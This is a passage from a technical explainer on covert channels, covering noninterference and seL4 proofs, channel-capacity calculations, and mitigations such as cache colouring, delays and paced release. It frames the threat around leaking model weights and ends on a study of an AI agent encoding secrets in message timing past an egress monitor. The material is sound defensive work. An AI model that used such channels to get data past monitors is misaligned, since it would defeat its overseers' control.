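An analyst can safely rule out a potential channel when the code provides a reason, as it does for "fork", but ruling one out because no way to use it comes to mind is riskier.

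Searching source code for timing channels produces potential channels for another reason. He and Gligor look for a variable that the sender can alter and that also appears in the condition of an "if" statement or loop that the receiver executes. The receiver may then be able to infer the variable's value from how long its request takes, but only if the two branches of the "if" statement take different amounts of time. No program can determine this in every case, because the problem is equivalent to the unsolvable halting problem. He and Gligor therefore assume that the times always differ and leave the analyst to remove the false alarms.

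### Noninterference

An analyst can also try to prove that a system has no covert channels. Noninterference is the property that nothing a high program does changes anything a low program can observe. Goguen and Meseguer gave the first general definition in 1982. Gligor's version treats the TCB as a machine that receives requests from processes and returns a response to each.

Let X be a high process and Y a low one. Let w be any sequence of requests since the machine started, ending with a request from Y, and let Y(w) be the response to that last request. Let w/X be the same sequence with all of X's requests deleted. Then X does not interfere with Y if, for every such sequence:

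Y(w) = Y(w/X)

Analysts test whether Y always gets the response it would have got if X had never made a request. The inode table fails this test. Suppose there is one free entry, X opens a file, and Y then tries to open another. Y gets an error, but its request would have succeeded without X's.

The definition covers the whole history because one of X's requests might not affect Y until much later. Analysts can't check every possible history, but the unwinding theorem, which Goguen and Meseguer proved in 1984, lets them check single requests instead. Two states are Y-equivalent if Y gets the same response to the same request in both, and if every request takes them to two states that are also Y-equivalent. According to the theorem, X does not interfere with Y if and only if every request from X takes each state to one that is Y-equivalent to it.

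To apply the theorem, the analyst labels the variables that make up the machine's state. Two states count as Y-equivalent if they agree on every variable at or below Y's label, which are the variables visible to Y. The analyst must then prove three things:

- The responses Y receives depend only on variables visible to Y.
- A request from a higher process does not change those variables.
- Any request turns equivalent states into equivalent states, so hidden variables cannot affect visible ones.

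The proof fails whether the number of free inode entries is labeled low or high, because the channel is real. If the label is low, a high process changes a variable visible to low processes by opening a file. If the label is high, the error message that the low process receives depends on a variable hidden from it. However, a poor choice of label can also make the proof fail where no channel exists. Millen warns that analysts who could not find the best choice "ended up with formal flows again", meaning false alarms like those from syntactic analysis.

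In *An Experience Using Two Covert Channel Analysis Techniques on a Real System* (1987), Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues applied both noninterference and the shared resource matrix to a high-level design of Honeywell's Secure Ada Target. According to Gligor, their paper also discusses the consequences of finding that a real operating system does not quite achieve noninterference. Analysts also used noninterference to find covert channels in LOCK, the Secure Ada Target's successor.

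Gligor considered the method best suited to showing that trusted processes are isolated from each other, and less suited to kernels, which have many shared variables. In 1993 no automated tool could handle a TCB of significant size, and analysis by hand might be impractical.

### The proof for seL4

Twenty years later, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved a form of noninterference for the 8,830 lines of C in the seL4 kernel, and a computer checked the proof. To their knowledge, it was the first complete proof of this kind for the actual code of a general-purpose kernel. seL4 can divide a computer into partitions, each large enough to hold a whole Linux system, and a policy specifies which partitions may send information to which. The proof assumes that all the programs in the partitions are malicious and working together.

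The seL4 proof establishes a property called nonleakage. Take two possible states of the system that agree on the scheduler's private state and on every partition that the policy allows to influence partition P, including P itself. They may differ in everything else, such as the secrets in other partitions. If the system runs for the same number of steps from each state, everything P can observe must be the same at the end. Nonleakage protects what is in a partition, but not the fact that it ran. seL4 runs its partitions on a fixed timetable, and the proof allows this timetable to be visible to every partition.

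An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the C code does only what a simpler specification allows. Murray and colleagues therefore did not have to reason about the code directly. They proved nonleakage for the specification, then used the earlier proof to extend the result to the code. If a specification permits two outcomes, which one the code produces could depend on a secret, so the team had to change the specification to remove every open choice whose outcome a program could observe. Their whole effort took about 51 person-months.

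The attempt to prove nonleakage also helped find channels, because each one blocked the proof until the team dealt with it. In seL4, a program needs a token called a capability to use an object, and the kernel deletes the object when its last capability is deleted. The effect of deleting a capability in one partition could therefore depend on whether another partition still had a capability to the same object. Nobody had explicitly considered this as a channel before. The team required a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, stored where no partition can reach it, so that the last one is never deleted.

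A second channel came from interrupts, the signals that devices send to make the processor stop and respond. The kernel did not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, so the proof requires every interrupt except the timer's to be turned off. Programs must repeatedly check their devices instead.

The proof also assumes that the hardware, the compiler, the startup code and about 450 lines of assembly code work correctly, and that the machine has only one processor. Heiser (2026) calls the compiler that seL4 uses "likely buggy", but the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that on some architectures, a further proof about the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler.

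The strongest restriction in the 2013 proof is its assumption that direct memory access is off. Direct memory access lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor. GPU servers depend on it, so the company in the running example could not rely on this proof for the machines that run its model.

The proof does not cover timing because its model of the machine measures time only in timer ticks. The model can represent which partition runs during each tick, but not whether a memory access within that tick was fast or slow. Murray and colleagues knew that some timing channels remained. For example, a partition can delay the start of the next partition's turn by making a system call just before its own turn ends. Shared caches create other timing channels. They argued that it is impossible to guarantee the absence of all such channels on ordinary hardware, although Sison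 (2026) describes work on adding defences against them to seL4's proofs.

### What the model leaves out

The proof does not exclude every storage channel either. Murray and colleagues imagine adapting seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small stores inside the processor) that the kernel never reads. If the kernel also failed to clear them when switching partitions, one partition could leave a message there for the next. The proof might still hold, because the model would not include the registers. *Time Protection* (2018) states that the proof rules out storage channels through any machine state that the kernel touches, but not through state that it does not use.

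The other methods have the same limitation. A flow tool examines the variables in a specification or program, and a matrix contains the attributes the analyst listed. A processor cache normally appears in neither. He and Gligor exclude hardware channels from their method because these depend on the machine, so two computers running the same TCB may have different ones.

A search can therefore show that its list of channels is complete for the model it used, but not for a real computer. Showing that would require a model that includes every part of the hardware that one program can affect and another can detect. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that its model leaves some of these parts out, and says that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute".

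A proof can be extended to more hardware, but the work is slow. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced that the confidentiality proof now covered AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. According to a talk abstract from the seL4 Summit (2026), the security proofs for AArch64 had to cover new kinds of object, including virtual processors. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists debugging and profiling interfaces among the features that no verified version covers. These interfaces deserve an analyst's attention, because profiling often relies on counters like those that carried messages between GPUs in *NVBleed*. A later release in 2026 followed an audit that included code outside the proofs, and the Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues it fixed.

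*Time Protection* concludes that the formal methods of 2018 could not prove that timing channels had been completely eliminated, and that measurement was essential. Measurement tests the real hardware, including parts that nobody has modelled. If two test programs communicate, the channel is certainly real, but if they fail, another pair using a different signal might still succeed.

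## How to calculate the rate of a covert channel

Once analysts confirm that a channel is real, they need to know how fast it can carry data. The Orange Book requires a system's developer to determine the maximum bandwidth of every channel found, which Gligor takes to mean the rate on a machine with no noise and no other users. Analysts can make a quick estimate from the average time per bit, but to calculate the rate exactly they must count all the messages that the two programs could send in a given time.

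### The average time per bit

Tsai and Gligor published the quick formula in 1988:

B = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

- B is the rate, in bits per second if the times are in seconds.
- b is the number of bits in each transmission, normally 1.
- Tr is the average time the receiver takes to read the shared variable and reset it for the next bit.
- Ts is the average time the sender takes to set the variable.
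- Tcs is the time the processor takes to switch from one process to the other, which it does twice per bit.

Gligor applies the formula to the inode table channel on the PS/2, where a full table means 1 and a free entry means 0. Opening a file took 12 milliseconds, closing one took 0.2, and each switch took 3. The time for each bit depends on the bit before it. For example, to send a second 1 in a row, the sender does nothing because the inode table is already full. The accompanying table lists all four cases, with the totals for the upgraded directory channel. All times are in milliseconds, and the totals include two switches.

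| Previous bit | New bit | Sender's work (inode table) | Receiver's work (inode table) | Total (inode table) | Total (upgraded directory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 446 |
| 0 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 30 | 3,056 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 18.4 | 468 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 3,026 |

For the inode table, the sender's work averages 3.05 milliseconds and the receiver's 12.1, so:

B = 1 / (12.1 + 3.05 + 6) = 1 / 21.15 milliseconds ≈ 47.3 bits per second

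The same calculation for the upgraded directory gives 1,730 + 13 + 6 = 1,749 milliseconds per bit, or 0.57 bits per second.

The formula assumes that the message contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s, but an attacker can choose a code that uses more 0s than 1s. In the upgraded directory channel, a 0 takes about half a second and a 1 takes over three seconds, so such a code might leak the secret sooner even though it would need more symbols.

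### Counting the possible messages

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, had already solved this problem for telegraphs, where a dash takes longer than a dot. His solution starts from the number of different messages that fit into a given time. If the sender can choose among N(t) messages lasting a time t, the choice conveys log₂ N(t) bits. Capacity is the number of bits per unit of time as the messages become very long:

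C = lim log₂ N(t) / t, as t → ∞

Suppose two programs share a processor, where every job lasts 10 milliseconds. The receiver submits one job after another and times them. If the sender stays idle, the receiver's job finishes after 10 milliseconds, which signals a 0. If the sender submits a job too, the receiver's job finishes after 20 milliseconds, which signals a 1.

Now count the messages, using 10 milliseconds as the unit of time. A message of length t begins either with a 0, which leaves t − 1 units for the rest, or with a 1, which leaves t − 2. So:

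N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

The numbers of possible messages of increasing length are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. There are 89 possible messages lasting 100 milliseconds, so each can carry about 6.5 bits. There are about 5.7 × 10²⁰ lasting one second, so each can carry 69.0 bits.

To find the limit, suppose that N(t) eventually grows in proportion to xᵗ for some number x. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by xᵗ gives:

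1/x + 1/x² = 1

The positive solution is x = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. The capacity is log₂ x ≈ 0.694 bits per 10 milliseconds, or 69.4 bits per second. The averaging formula gives one bit per 15 milliseconds, or 66.7 bits per second. The attacker gains the difference with a code in which about 62% of the symbols are 0s.

The receiver must also start each new job as soon as the last one returns. *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1992) compares this with a simpler strategy in which the receiver starts a job every two units of time, even if the last one returned sooner. On a quiet machine, the simpler strategy yields one bit per 20 milliseconds, or 50 bits per second, because the receiver wastes the time saved by each 0.

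### When the time depends on the previous bit

In the processor example, each symbol always takes the same time. The inode table needs a slightly longer calculation, because the time to send a bit depends on whether the table is already full. Shannon's telegraph had the same complication. Cook's *Channel capacity of a telegraph* explains that the telegraph needed two states, depending on whether the last symbol was a space.

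In 1989 Millen applied Shannon's method to covert channels. The analyst draws a graph with a node for each state of the channel and an arrow for each symbol, then writes on each arrow how long the symbol takes to send. Gligor says two states are enough for most channels of practical interest, because usually only the last bit matters.

Let N₀(t) be the number of messages of length t that can follow a 0, and N₁(t) the number that can follow a 1. Write t₀₁ for the time to send a 1 after a 0, and so on for the other three cases. Then:

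N₀(t) = N₀(t − t₀₀) + N₁(t − t₀₁)

N₁(t) = N₀(t − t₁₀) + N₁(t − t₁₁)

Both numbers eventually grow in proportion to xᵗ, with the same x. Substituting this and eliminating the constants leaves one equation:

(1 − x^(−t₀₀)) × (1 − x^(−t₁₁)) = x^(−(t₀₁ + t₁₀))

The capacity is log₂ x, where x is the largest solution. With the inode table's times in milliseconds, x is about 1.0336, which gives 47.63 bits per second. The averaging formula gave almost the same result, 47.28, because three of the four times are nearly equal and an attacker gains little by favouring one symbol.

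For the upgraded directory, x ≈ 1.000516 per millisecond, and the capacity is 0.74 bits per second. This is 30% more than the averaging formula gave, and the attacker reaches it by making about 79% of the symbols 0s. Gligor's guide has the same x but gives the capacity as 0.512 bits per second. That must be an arithmetic error, since two programs that used 0s and 1s equally often would already achieve 0.57 bits per second.

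The two methods' results can differ by much more if a designer slows down only some of the calls. Gligor warns about this for delays added to error messages. Suppose Secure Xenix delayed every failed attempt to open a file by one second. In the inode table channel, only 1s would take longer to send. The averaging formula would put the new rate at 1.9 bits per second, but the capacity would be about 4.2, because the attacker could switch to a code in which only one symbol in twenty is a 1. A designer who relied on the averaging formula would underestimate the channel's capacity by more than half.

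Asarin and Dima (2010) point out that Millen's model assumes that the time for each bit is known and that a given symbol in a given state always has the same result. When the system might respond in several ways, it may not be possible to calculate the capacity exactly. Their paper, *On the computation of covert channel capacity*, gives upper and lower bounds for such channels and an exact capacity for some of them.

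### Counters and calls that reveal more than one bit

Some channels do not fit a graph with a few states. A process identifier can increase by any amount between two readings, so the sender can transmit a number instead of a single bit. In *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, Shieh (1999) calls these infinite-state channels and works out how many bits to send at once.

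Suppose that increasing a counter by one takes 1 millisecond, and that reading it, resetting it and switching processes take 50 milliseconds in total. Sending one bit at a time takes 50.5 milliseconds on average, which gives about 20 bits per second. If the sender instead increases the counter by anything from 0 to 31, each transmission carries five bits and takes at most 81 milliseconds, so the rate is at least about 62 bits per second. Sending many more bits at once would not help, because each additional bit doubles the number of values the sender may have to count through.

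A single call can also reveal the state of several variables. When a program creates a file on Trusted Xenix, the later name of Secure Xenix, the system checks for a free inode, then for a lock on the file, then for space in the file table. It stops at the first failure and returns an error message specific to that check, so the receiver sees one of four outcomes, either success or one of three errors. The call therefore carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, rather than the 3 bits it could carry if the receiver saw the result of every check. In general, Shieh gives log₂(N + 1) bits per call for N variables checked in sequence, if every outcome takes the same time.

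These cases show that a capacity applies only to a particular scheme. For the inode table, 47.63 bits per second is the maximum for two programs that use one free entry and two symbols. A scheme that the analyst has not thought of could be faster.

### Getting the times right

Both methods need accurate times for the system calls, and the call with the shortest time may be useless to an attacker. In Shieh's measurements, a UNIX call that changes the size of a file took 0.4 milliseconds to enlarge a file and 420 milliseconds to shrink one. Only shrinking frees disk blocks, so an analyst who used the faster time for a channel based on free blocks would greatly overstate its rate. Gligor notes that this mistake is harmful if the designer then slows the system down to deal with a threat that does not exist.

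Switching times are harder to measure, because another process may run in between. Gligor recommends repeating the measurement, perhaps a hundred thousand times, with few processes on the machine, and using the smallest value. The results also depend on the hardware, including the amount of memory, since a machine with too little spends time moving data to and from disk.

When Shieh tested channels with real programs, the channels ran slower than estimated. Other users slowed the programs down or introduced errors. In many resource-exhaustion channels, using up the resource slowed the whole machine so much that the test programs could not send one bit per second. For these channels, Shieh suggests timing how long the receiver takes to get the error message, which still gives an upper limit on the rate.

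### Adding noise

If some bits arrive wrong, the attacker has to spend part of the channel's capacity on correcting them. The calculation uses entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For something that happens with probability q and otherwise does not, the entropy in bits is:

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Let X be the symbol that the sender puts in and Y the one that the receiver gets. The mutual information between them is:

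I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The mutual information between the sent symbol X and the received symbol Y is the receiver's uncertainty about X before seeing Y minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. The capacity per symbol is the largest mutual information the sender can achieve by choosing how often to send each symbol.

In a binary symmetric channel, 0s and 1s are equally likely to be flipped. Suppose this happens to 10% of them, and the sender uses both equally often. Before each bit, the receiver is uncertain by 1 bit. Afterwards the receiver is 90% sure of the answer, which leaves H(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The capacity is therefore:

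C = 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits per symbol

If random errors flipped 10% of the bits sent through the inode table channel, its capacity would fall from 47 bits per second to about 25. The loss is this large because the receiver cannot tell which bits are wrong. At an error rate of 50%, the capacity would be zero because the bits received would be unrelated to the bits sent.

When symbols take different times, the attacker has to balance information against speed. The capacity per unit of time is then the largest value of:

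I(X; Y) / E(T)

where E(T) is the average time per symbol. Moskowitz and colleagues reduced this to a simple equation for channels in which only the shorter symbol is noisy. In the shared processor channel, for example, another program's job can turn a 0 into a 1. Let p be the probability that a 0 arrives correctly, and let q = 1 − p. For symbols of one and two units of time, the equation is:

k/x + 1/x² = 1, where k = p × q^(q/p)

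Without noise, k is 1 and the equation reduces to the earlier golden-ratio equation. If one 0 in ten is received incorrectly, k is about 0.697 and x is about 1.407, so the capacity falls from 69.4 to 49.3 bits per second.

### Why analysts assume a quiet machine

Analysts can calculate the effect of noise, but they normally leave it out. Gligor's guide tells them to assume that only the sender and receiver are running and that synchronizing the two takes no time. Other processes may slow a channel, but nobody can count on that. In the running example, an attacker whose channel is too noisy during the day can wait until the researchers go home.

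The analyst treats synchronization time as zero to ensure that the estimate is not too low. The two programs agree on their method in private, so the analyst cannot know how long synchronization will take.

Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, shows how much a channel's capacity can depend on what other users do. His example is a machine that stores a single bit, which any user can flip. The receiver looks at the bit to find out whether the sender has flipped it an odd or even number of times. If the receiver knows what the other users did, the capacity is one bit per look. If the receiver knows nothing about their actions, and they are as likely to flip the bit an odd number of times as an even number, the capacity is zero.

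Noninterference fails in both cases because the sender's flips affect what the receiver sees. Millen calls noninterference pessimistic because it implicitly allows for other users who are known to the attacker or under the attacker's control. He also proved that the capacity is zero if noninterference holds and the sender's actions are independent of everyone else's. An analyst who has proved noninterference for a pair of programs therefore has no rate to calculate, at least within the model used for the proof.

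Converting Millen's result from bits per look to bits per second requires knowing how often the receiver looks. A receiver that looks too often will usually do so before the sender has had time to act, while one that looks rarely may receive a full bit each time but wait a long time for it.

### Adding up several channels

Gligor estimates the total rate of several channels running in parallel on different processors by treating the switching time as zero and adding the individual rates. Without its two switches, the inode table channel would need 15.15 milliseconds per bit instead of 21.15, which gives 66 bits per second. Four such channels running at once would carry at most 264 bits per second.

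For channels that take turns on one processor, the approximation removes only the switching time, so it helps more when switching takes up a larger share of the total. The upgraded directory channel spends 6 of its 1,749 milliseconds on switches, so using eight directories at a time would barely make it faster.

The total rate of several covert channels is lower if they interfere with each other, as happens with the three variables that a program observes by creating a file. The Orange Book does not require analysts to consider aggregation, but Gligor recommends that they do.

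### When capacity is the wrong measure

Capacity describes what happens in the long run, and an attacker may need only a short message. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels - Here to Stay?*, illustrate the problem with a channel that has no noise but keeps getting slower. The first bit takes 1 tick, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits therefore takes:

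1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks

The capacity is the limit of n / (2ⁿ − 1) as n grows, which is zero. Yet the channel delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks without error. With a tick of 10 milliseconds, it would send a four-digit PIN, which fits into 14 bits, in under three minutes. Thirty bits would take about four months, and a 128-bit encryption key would take far longer than the age of the universe.

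Their other example is a channel that sends 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, because 100 bits divided by an ever longer time approaches zero. Gligor calls a channel that transfers a fixed amount of data and then disappears a transient channel, and says it needs analysis if the amount is large. Moskowitz and Kang argue that a small amount is enough to leak some secrets.

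Capacity can also overstate the rate of a short leak. The processor channel has a capacity of 69.4 bits per second, but only 89 possible messages fit into its first 100 milliseconds, which corresponds to a rate of 65 bits per second. The gap is wider on noisy channels, where getting close to capacity may require long and complicated codes. The sender of a short message has to use a less efficient code or accept more errors.

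Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a small message criterion, to be used alongside capacity. Whoever sets the security policy decides how much leakage to tolerate in terms of three quantities:

- **Length:** how many bits the message has.
- **Fidelity:** what percentage of the message arrives correctly.
- **Time:** how long the transmission takes.

A policy might, for example, forbid any channel that could leak 128 bits with 95% fidelity within a year. The channel that slows down and the one that sends 100 bits at once would both pass this test, though the second would fail a test for 100-bit secrets. Moskowitz and Kang suggest a tighter criterion for more sensitive data but propose no values.

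Fidelity is the hardest of the three to set. A report with 5% of its bits wrong may still be readable, and an encryption key with the same error rate may still be usable. A 128-bit key with 95% of its bits correct has about six wrong ones. There are fewer than six billion ways to choose up to six bits out of 128, and an attacker with an encrypted file to test them on could try them all by computer. A threshold for keys therefore has to account for the errors an attacker can correct by guessing, as well as the bits received.

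Capacity is a good measure of how fast a large file, such as a checkpoint, could leak. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so 100 extra bits at the start make no difference, and a channel that takes twice as long for each successive bit would never send more than a tiny fraction of the file. The attacker needs a channel that sustains a steady rate, and capacity is the highest such rate. The sender also has time to calibrate the channel and use long codes, so a real leak could come reasonably close to the calculated figure if little else were running on the machine.

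For passwords, keys and other short secrets, an analyst needs to know how soon the channel could deliver the whole secret, counting any initial burst. The size of the file that contains the secret doesn't matter, because a Trojan horse that can read a gigabyte of logs can search them for a password and send only the password.

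## Closing, slowing and auditing covert channels

Once designers have found a covert channel and know its rate, they can remove it, slow it, or leave it open and log its use. The Orange Book bases its recommended response on the channel's rate. Removal gives the best protection but is usually the most expensive option, because most covert channels come from sharing, and sharing makes a large computer economical.

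### Dividing resources by label

The inode table channel works because high and low processes take entries from the same table. If the company gave "weights" processes one half of the table and "general" processes the other, a "weights" process could fill only its own half, and "general" processes could not detect this. But "general" jobs would then fail whenever their half was full, even if the other half was empty. Gligor warns that dividing memory this way can seriously reduce performance. Dividing names reduces it much less. UNIX System V, for example, can give each level its own names for message queues and shared memory without a significant loss of speed.

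Some hardware, such as the bus that connects processors to memory, cannot be divided among users or processes. Gligor suggests dividing its use in time, by letting processes run simultaneously only if they have the same label. How much processor time this wastes depends on the mix of jobs. A company with hundreds of jobs labeled "general" and a few labeled "weights" could fill the machine with each kind in turn. If every waiting process had a different label, all but one of the processors would be idle.

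Separation can also make a system less reliable. Low programs may send data to high ones, but they usually need an acknowledgement, and a high program can signal by varying when it sends one. Moskowitz and Kang discuss a payroll database in which a low program sends a high one a request to calculate the week's pay, then resets the record of hours worked. A proposed filter closes the channel by blocking the high program's reply and immediately sending the low program an empty one. The empty reply doesn't show whether the high program received the request, so the database has to keep old versions of the hours in case they have not been read yet. It may run out of space and delete a version before the high program reads it. Moskowitz and Kang conclude that many practical systems can never eliminate covert channels completely.

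### Time protection in seL4

Dividing the operating system's tables does not stop signals through the processor's caches. Time protection is a set of operating-system mechanisms meant to stop them. Qian Ge and colleagues built these mechanisms into an experimental version of seL4 and reported their tests in *Time Protection*.

They divide the larger caches by colouring. The address of a page of memory determines which part of the cache can hold its contents, and pages that compete for the same part have the same colour. The number of colours is:

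colours = cache size / (associativity × page size)

Associativity is the number of places in the cache that can hold a given piece of data. The tested Intel processor has a 256-kilobyte second-level cache with an associativity of 8. With 4-kilobyte pages, that gives 8 colours. If "weights" programs get memory in four of the colours and "general" programs get the other four, neither can displace the other's data. The first-level cache holds 32 kilobytes and has only one colour, so the kernel has to flush (empty) it whenever the processor switches between labels. The kernel also flushes other small stores in the processor core, such as the branch predictor.

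Colouring the programs' memory still leaves a channel through the kernel, because both programs use the same kernel code. In one test, the sender made one of three system calls or none, and the receiver counted its own cache misses to tell which. This channel carried 395 bits per second. Giving each label its own copy of the kernel reduced it to 0.0006 bits per 2-millisecond round, which would be about 0.3 bits per second. Ge and colleagues consider this negligible, but it did not qualify as noise under their statistical test.

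Flushing the cache creates another channel, because the processor must first write changed data back to memory, which takes longer if the last program changed a lot. The kernel therefore pads every switch to a fixed time longer than the slowest flush. The system's designer chooses this time, according to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019). On an Arm processor, the flush channel carried 1.4 bits per measurement without padding. With padding, the measured leak was no higher than noise alone could produce, although that noise could have hidden a leak of about 0.2 bits.

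Each device interrupt also belongs to one label, and the kernel blocks it while programs with another label run. This lets programs use interrupts, whereas the 2013 proof of seL4 held only if they did not.

The costs were small when programs took turns of 10 milliseconds:

| Cost | Intel processor | Arm processor |
|---|---|---|
| Switch without protection | 0.2 to 0.5 microseconds | 0.7 to 1.6 microseconds |
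| Switch with time protection, before padding | 30 microseconds | 27 to 31 microseconds |
| Padded switch | 58.8 microseconds | 62.5 microseconds |
| Switch that flushes every cache instead | 271 microseconds | 414 microseconds |
| Slowdown from padding | About 0.7% | 0.2 to 0.4% |
| Slowdown from having half the cache | Under 2% for most programs | Under 1% for most programs |

The worst slowdown on the Arm processor was 6.5%, for a program that needed a lot of cache. Some programs ran faster with protection when they shared a processor with an attacker, because the attacker could no longer displace their data.

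The protection was incomplete on the Intel processor. A channel through the second-level cache fell from 2.7 bits per measurement to 0.05. Ge and colleagues attribute the remaining leak to the prefetcher, which loads data before a program asks for it. Turning it off reduced the leak to 0.0064 bits, still slightly above the threshold for noise.

The design also requires that programs with different labels never run at the same time, even on different cores, because they could signal to each other through the memory bus. Ge and colleagues think current hardware probably cannot prevent that. The company would have to stop every "general" job on a machine while a "weights" job ran there, as in Gligor's scheme for dividing time. Ge and colleagues tested only ordinary processors, so their results do not cover the GPUs that would run the company's model.

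### New hardware and an unfinished proof

According to the research group's project page, also called *Time Protection*, complete time protection is impossible on present hardware because processors lack a reliable way to clear everything that one program can leave behind for the next. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) added an instruction called fence.t to an open-source processor based on RISC-V, a free instruction set. It clears the vulnerable state in the core and makes the time taken to switch programs independent of what ran before. A RISC-V task group is considering fence.t for the standard.

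Researchers are also trying to extend seL4's security proofs to timing channels. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* explains how to do this without reasoning about time directly. If a program's speed depends only on its own part of the cache and on state that the kernel has reset, another program's secrets cannot affect that speed. The proof therefore has to show that when the kernel works for one program, it touches only memory addresses in that program's partition.

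The work stopped when its funding ran out and restarted in January 2025 with German government money. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) describes its state in September 2025. The team originally planned to make seL4's abstract model record every address the kernel touched. Many existing proofs relied on parts of the model staying unchanged, and the new record broke them in more than 685 places, not counting those the team had already fixed. The team now aims to prove that the kernel's references to objects never point outside a fixed set of addresses. It has not finished this proof for the abstract model.

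The result must then carry over to the C code, which touches some addresses that the abstract model omits. Liang (2025) worked on this step in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*. Even a finished proof would apply only to suitable processors. Sison (2026) says in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that it relies "entirely on a new hardware–software contract", a set of guarantees about how the processor behaves.

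The planned proof also begins with programs that cannot communicate at all, whereas label rules let a "weights" program read "general" data. If the two programs share memory for this purpose, the "weights" program's reads can displace data in the cache, and the "general" program can detect the delay. Sison reports tests of several remedies:

- Copying the data between separate areas of memory closes the channel, but adds about 19% to 34% to the cost of each page.
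- Reserving some colours for shared memory wastes cache, since typical Arm boards have only 16 colours.
- Clearing the shared data from the cache in software still leaks if the shared area is large.

The team has since turned to a RISC-V system whose hardware can divide the cache and flush each part separately.

### Delays, random identifiers and decoy processes

Slowing a channel is often easier than closing it. For a resource-exhaustion channel, the designer can delay the error message that appears when the resource runs out. Gligor recommends this because such errors are rare in normal use, so most users would never notice the delay.

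The delay may have to be long. With the inode table's timings from the PS/2, Millen's method gives the following results:

| Delay on each failed attempt to open a file | Channel's capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 47.6 bits per second |
| 1 second | 4.2 bits per second |
| 6.3 seconds | 1 bit per second |
| 96 seconds | 0.1 bits per second |

The last reduction, to a tenth of the rate, requires a delay about fifteen times as long because the attacker adapts by sending fewer 1s. These figures also assume that the receiver waits for each error. A receiver that used a new process for each attempt could stop waiting after 20 milliseconds, record a 1 and start the next attempt. To prevent this, the system would have to delay all of that user's processes together.

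Designers must also decide where in the code to put the delay. Several system calls may reveal the same variable, and each call may reach it by several routes. A delay in a low-level function that all the calls use covers every route. But it has to be long enough for the fastest call, so it slows the others more than necessary. Delays in higher-level code can be set to suit each call, but it may not be possible to tell at that level which channel is in use. When UNIX fails to create a file, for example, it returns the same error for a full file table as for a full inode table. Gligor advises making delays adjustable, because faster hardware needs longer ones.

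Delays do not suit event-count channels because programs constantly use the operations that would be delayed. The system can instead choose each new process identifier at random from the unused numbers. The receiver then learns almost nothing by comparing two identifiers, and performance is barely affected. Randomisation works less well when there are few numbers to choose from, so the designer may then also have to delay the calls that read them.

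The system can also run spurious processes, which change shared variables at random and take up time between the sender's turns and the receiver's. They are estimated to cut a typical channel's rate by up to about 75%, which would leave the inode table channel with about 12 bits per second. They also slow everyone else's work.

Wei-Ming Hu's "fuzzy time", developed in 1991 for a secure operating-system kernel on VAX computers, works against timing channels in general. It gives programs only a virtual clock and randomly varies how that clock relates to real time. The receiver can still measure a delay, but less accurately. Gligor puts the performance loss at 5% to 6% and considers the method practical even where speed matters.

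### Why random delays are not enough

Random delays make each measurement less reliable, but an attacker can repeat the signal and take an average. Suppose the sender makes a reply 10 milliseconds later to send a 1, and the system adds a random delay with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. One reply tells the receiver almost nothing. If the sender repeats each bit n times, the standard deviation of the average is:

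100 / √n milliseconds

With 1,600 repetitions this is 2.5 milliseconds, and the receiver gets about 98% of the bits right. Doubling the random delay would force the attacker to send four times as many repetitions, but no finite delay would close the channel.

Wu and Ford (2015), in *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland*, similarly criticize early proposals to add random noise because they offered no formal limit on the leak. Their system, Deterland, runs each customer's software in a virtual machine whose only clock counts the instructions it has executed. Hiding the real clock would not be enough, because a program can make its own by having one thread count in a loop while another works. Deterland also holds back all output until the end of a fixed interval, so an outside observer learns in which interval a program produced its output, but not when within that interval.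 The slowdown was under 10% for some settings and programs, mainly programs that did long calculations or could tolerate delay, and greater for interactive ones.

A system can also guarantee a limit without using fixed intervals. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) showed in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* that a system can keep the leak below any chosen bound by delaying outputs, though this reduces performance. The system releases outputs on a schedule predicted from information that is not secret. If the program misses the schedule, observers learn something, so the system doubles its future delays to make another miss less likely. Wu and Ford point out that a program that keeps missing its schedule could slow down without limit.

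Fixed-rate release removes the timing signal altogether if the system sends a message of the same size at every scheduled time, using a dummy message when it has no real one. The observer then sees the same pattern whatever the program does.

### Paced release for AI agents

An AI agent can leak a secret by varying the time between the messages it sends. Metere (2026) tested defences against this in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. The attacker controls what the agent sends and when, but not the monitor that every message must pass through. In each of 20 trials, the agent encoded a random secret in the intervals between messages, the monitor changed the sending times, and a receiver tried to recover the secret.

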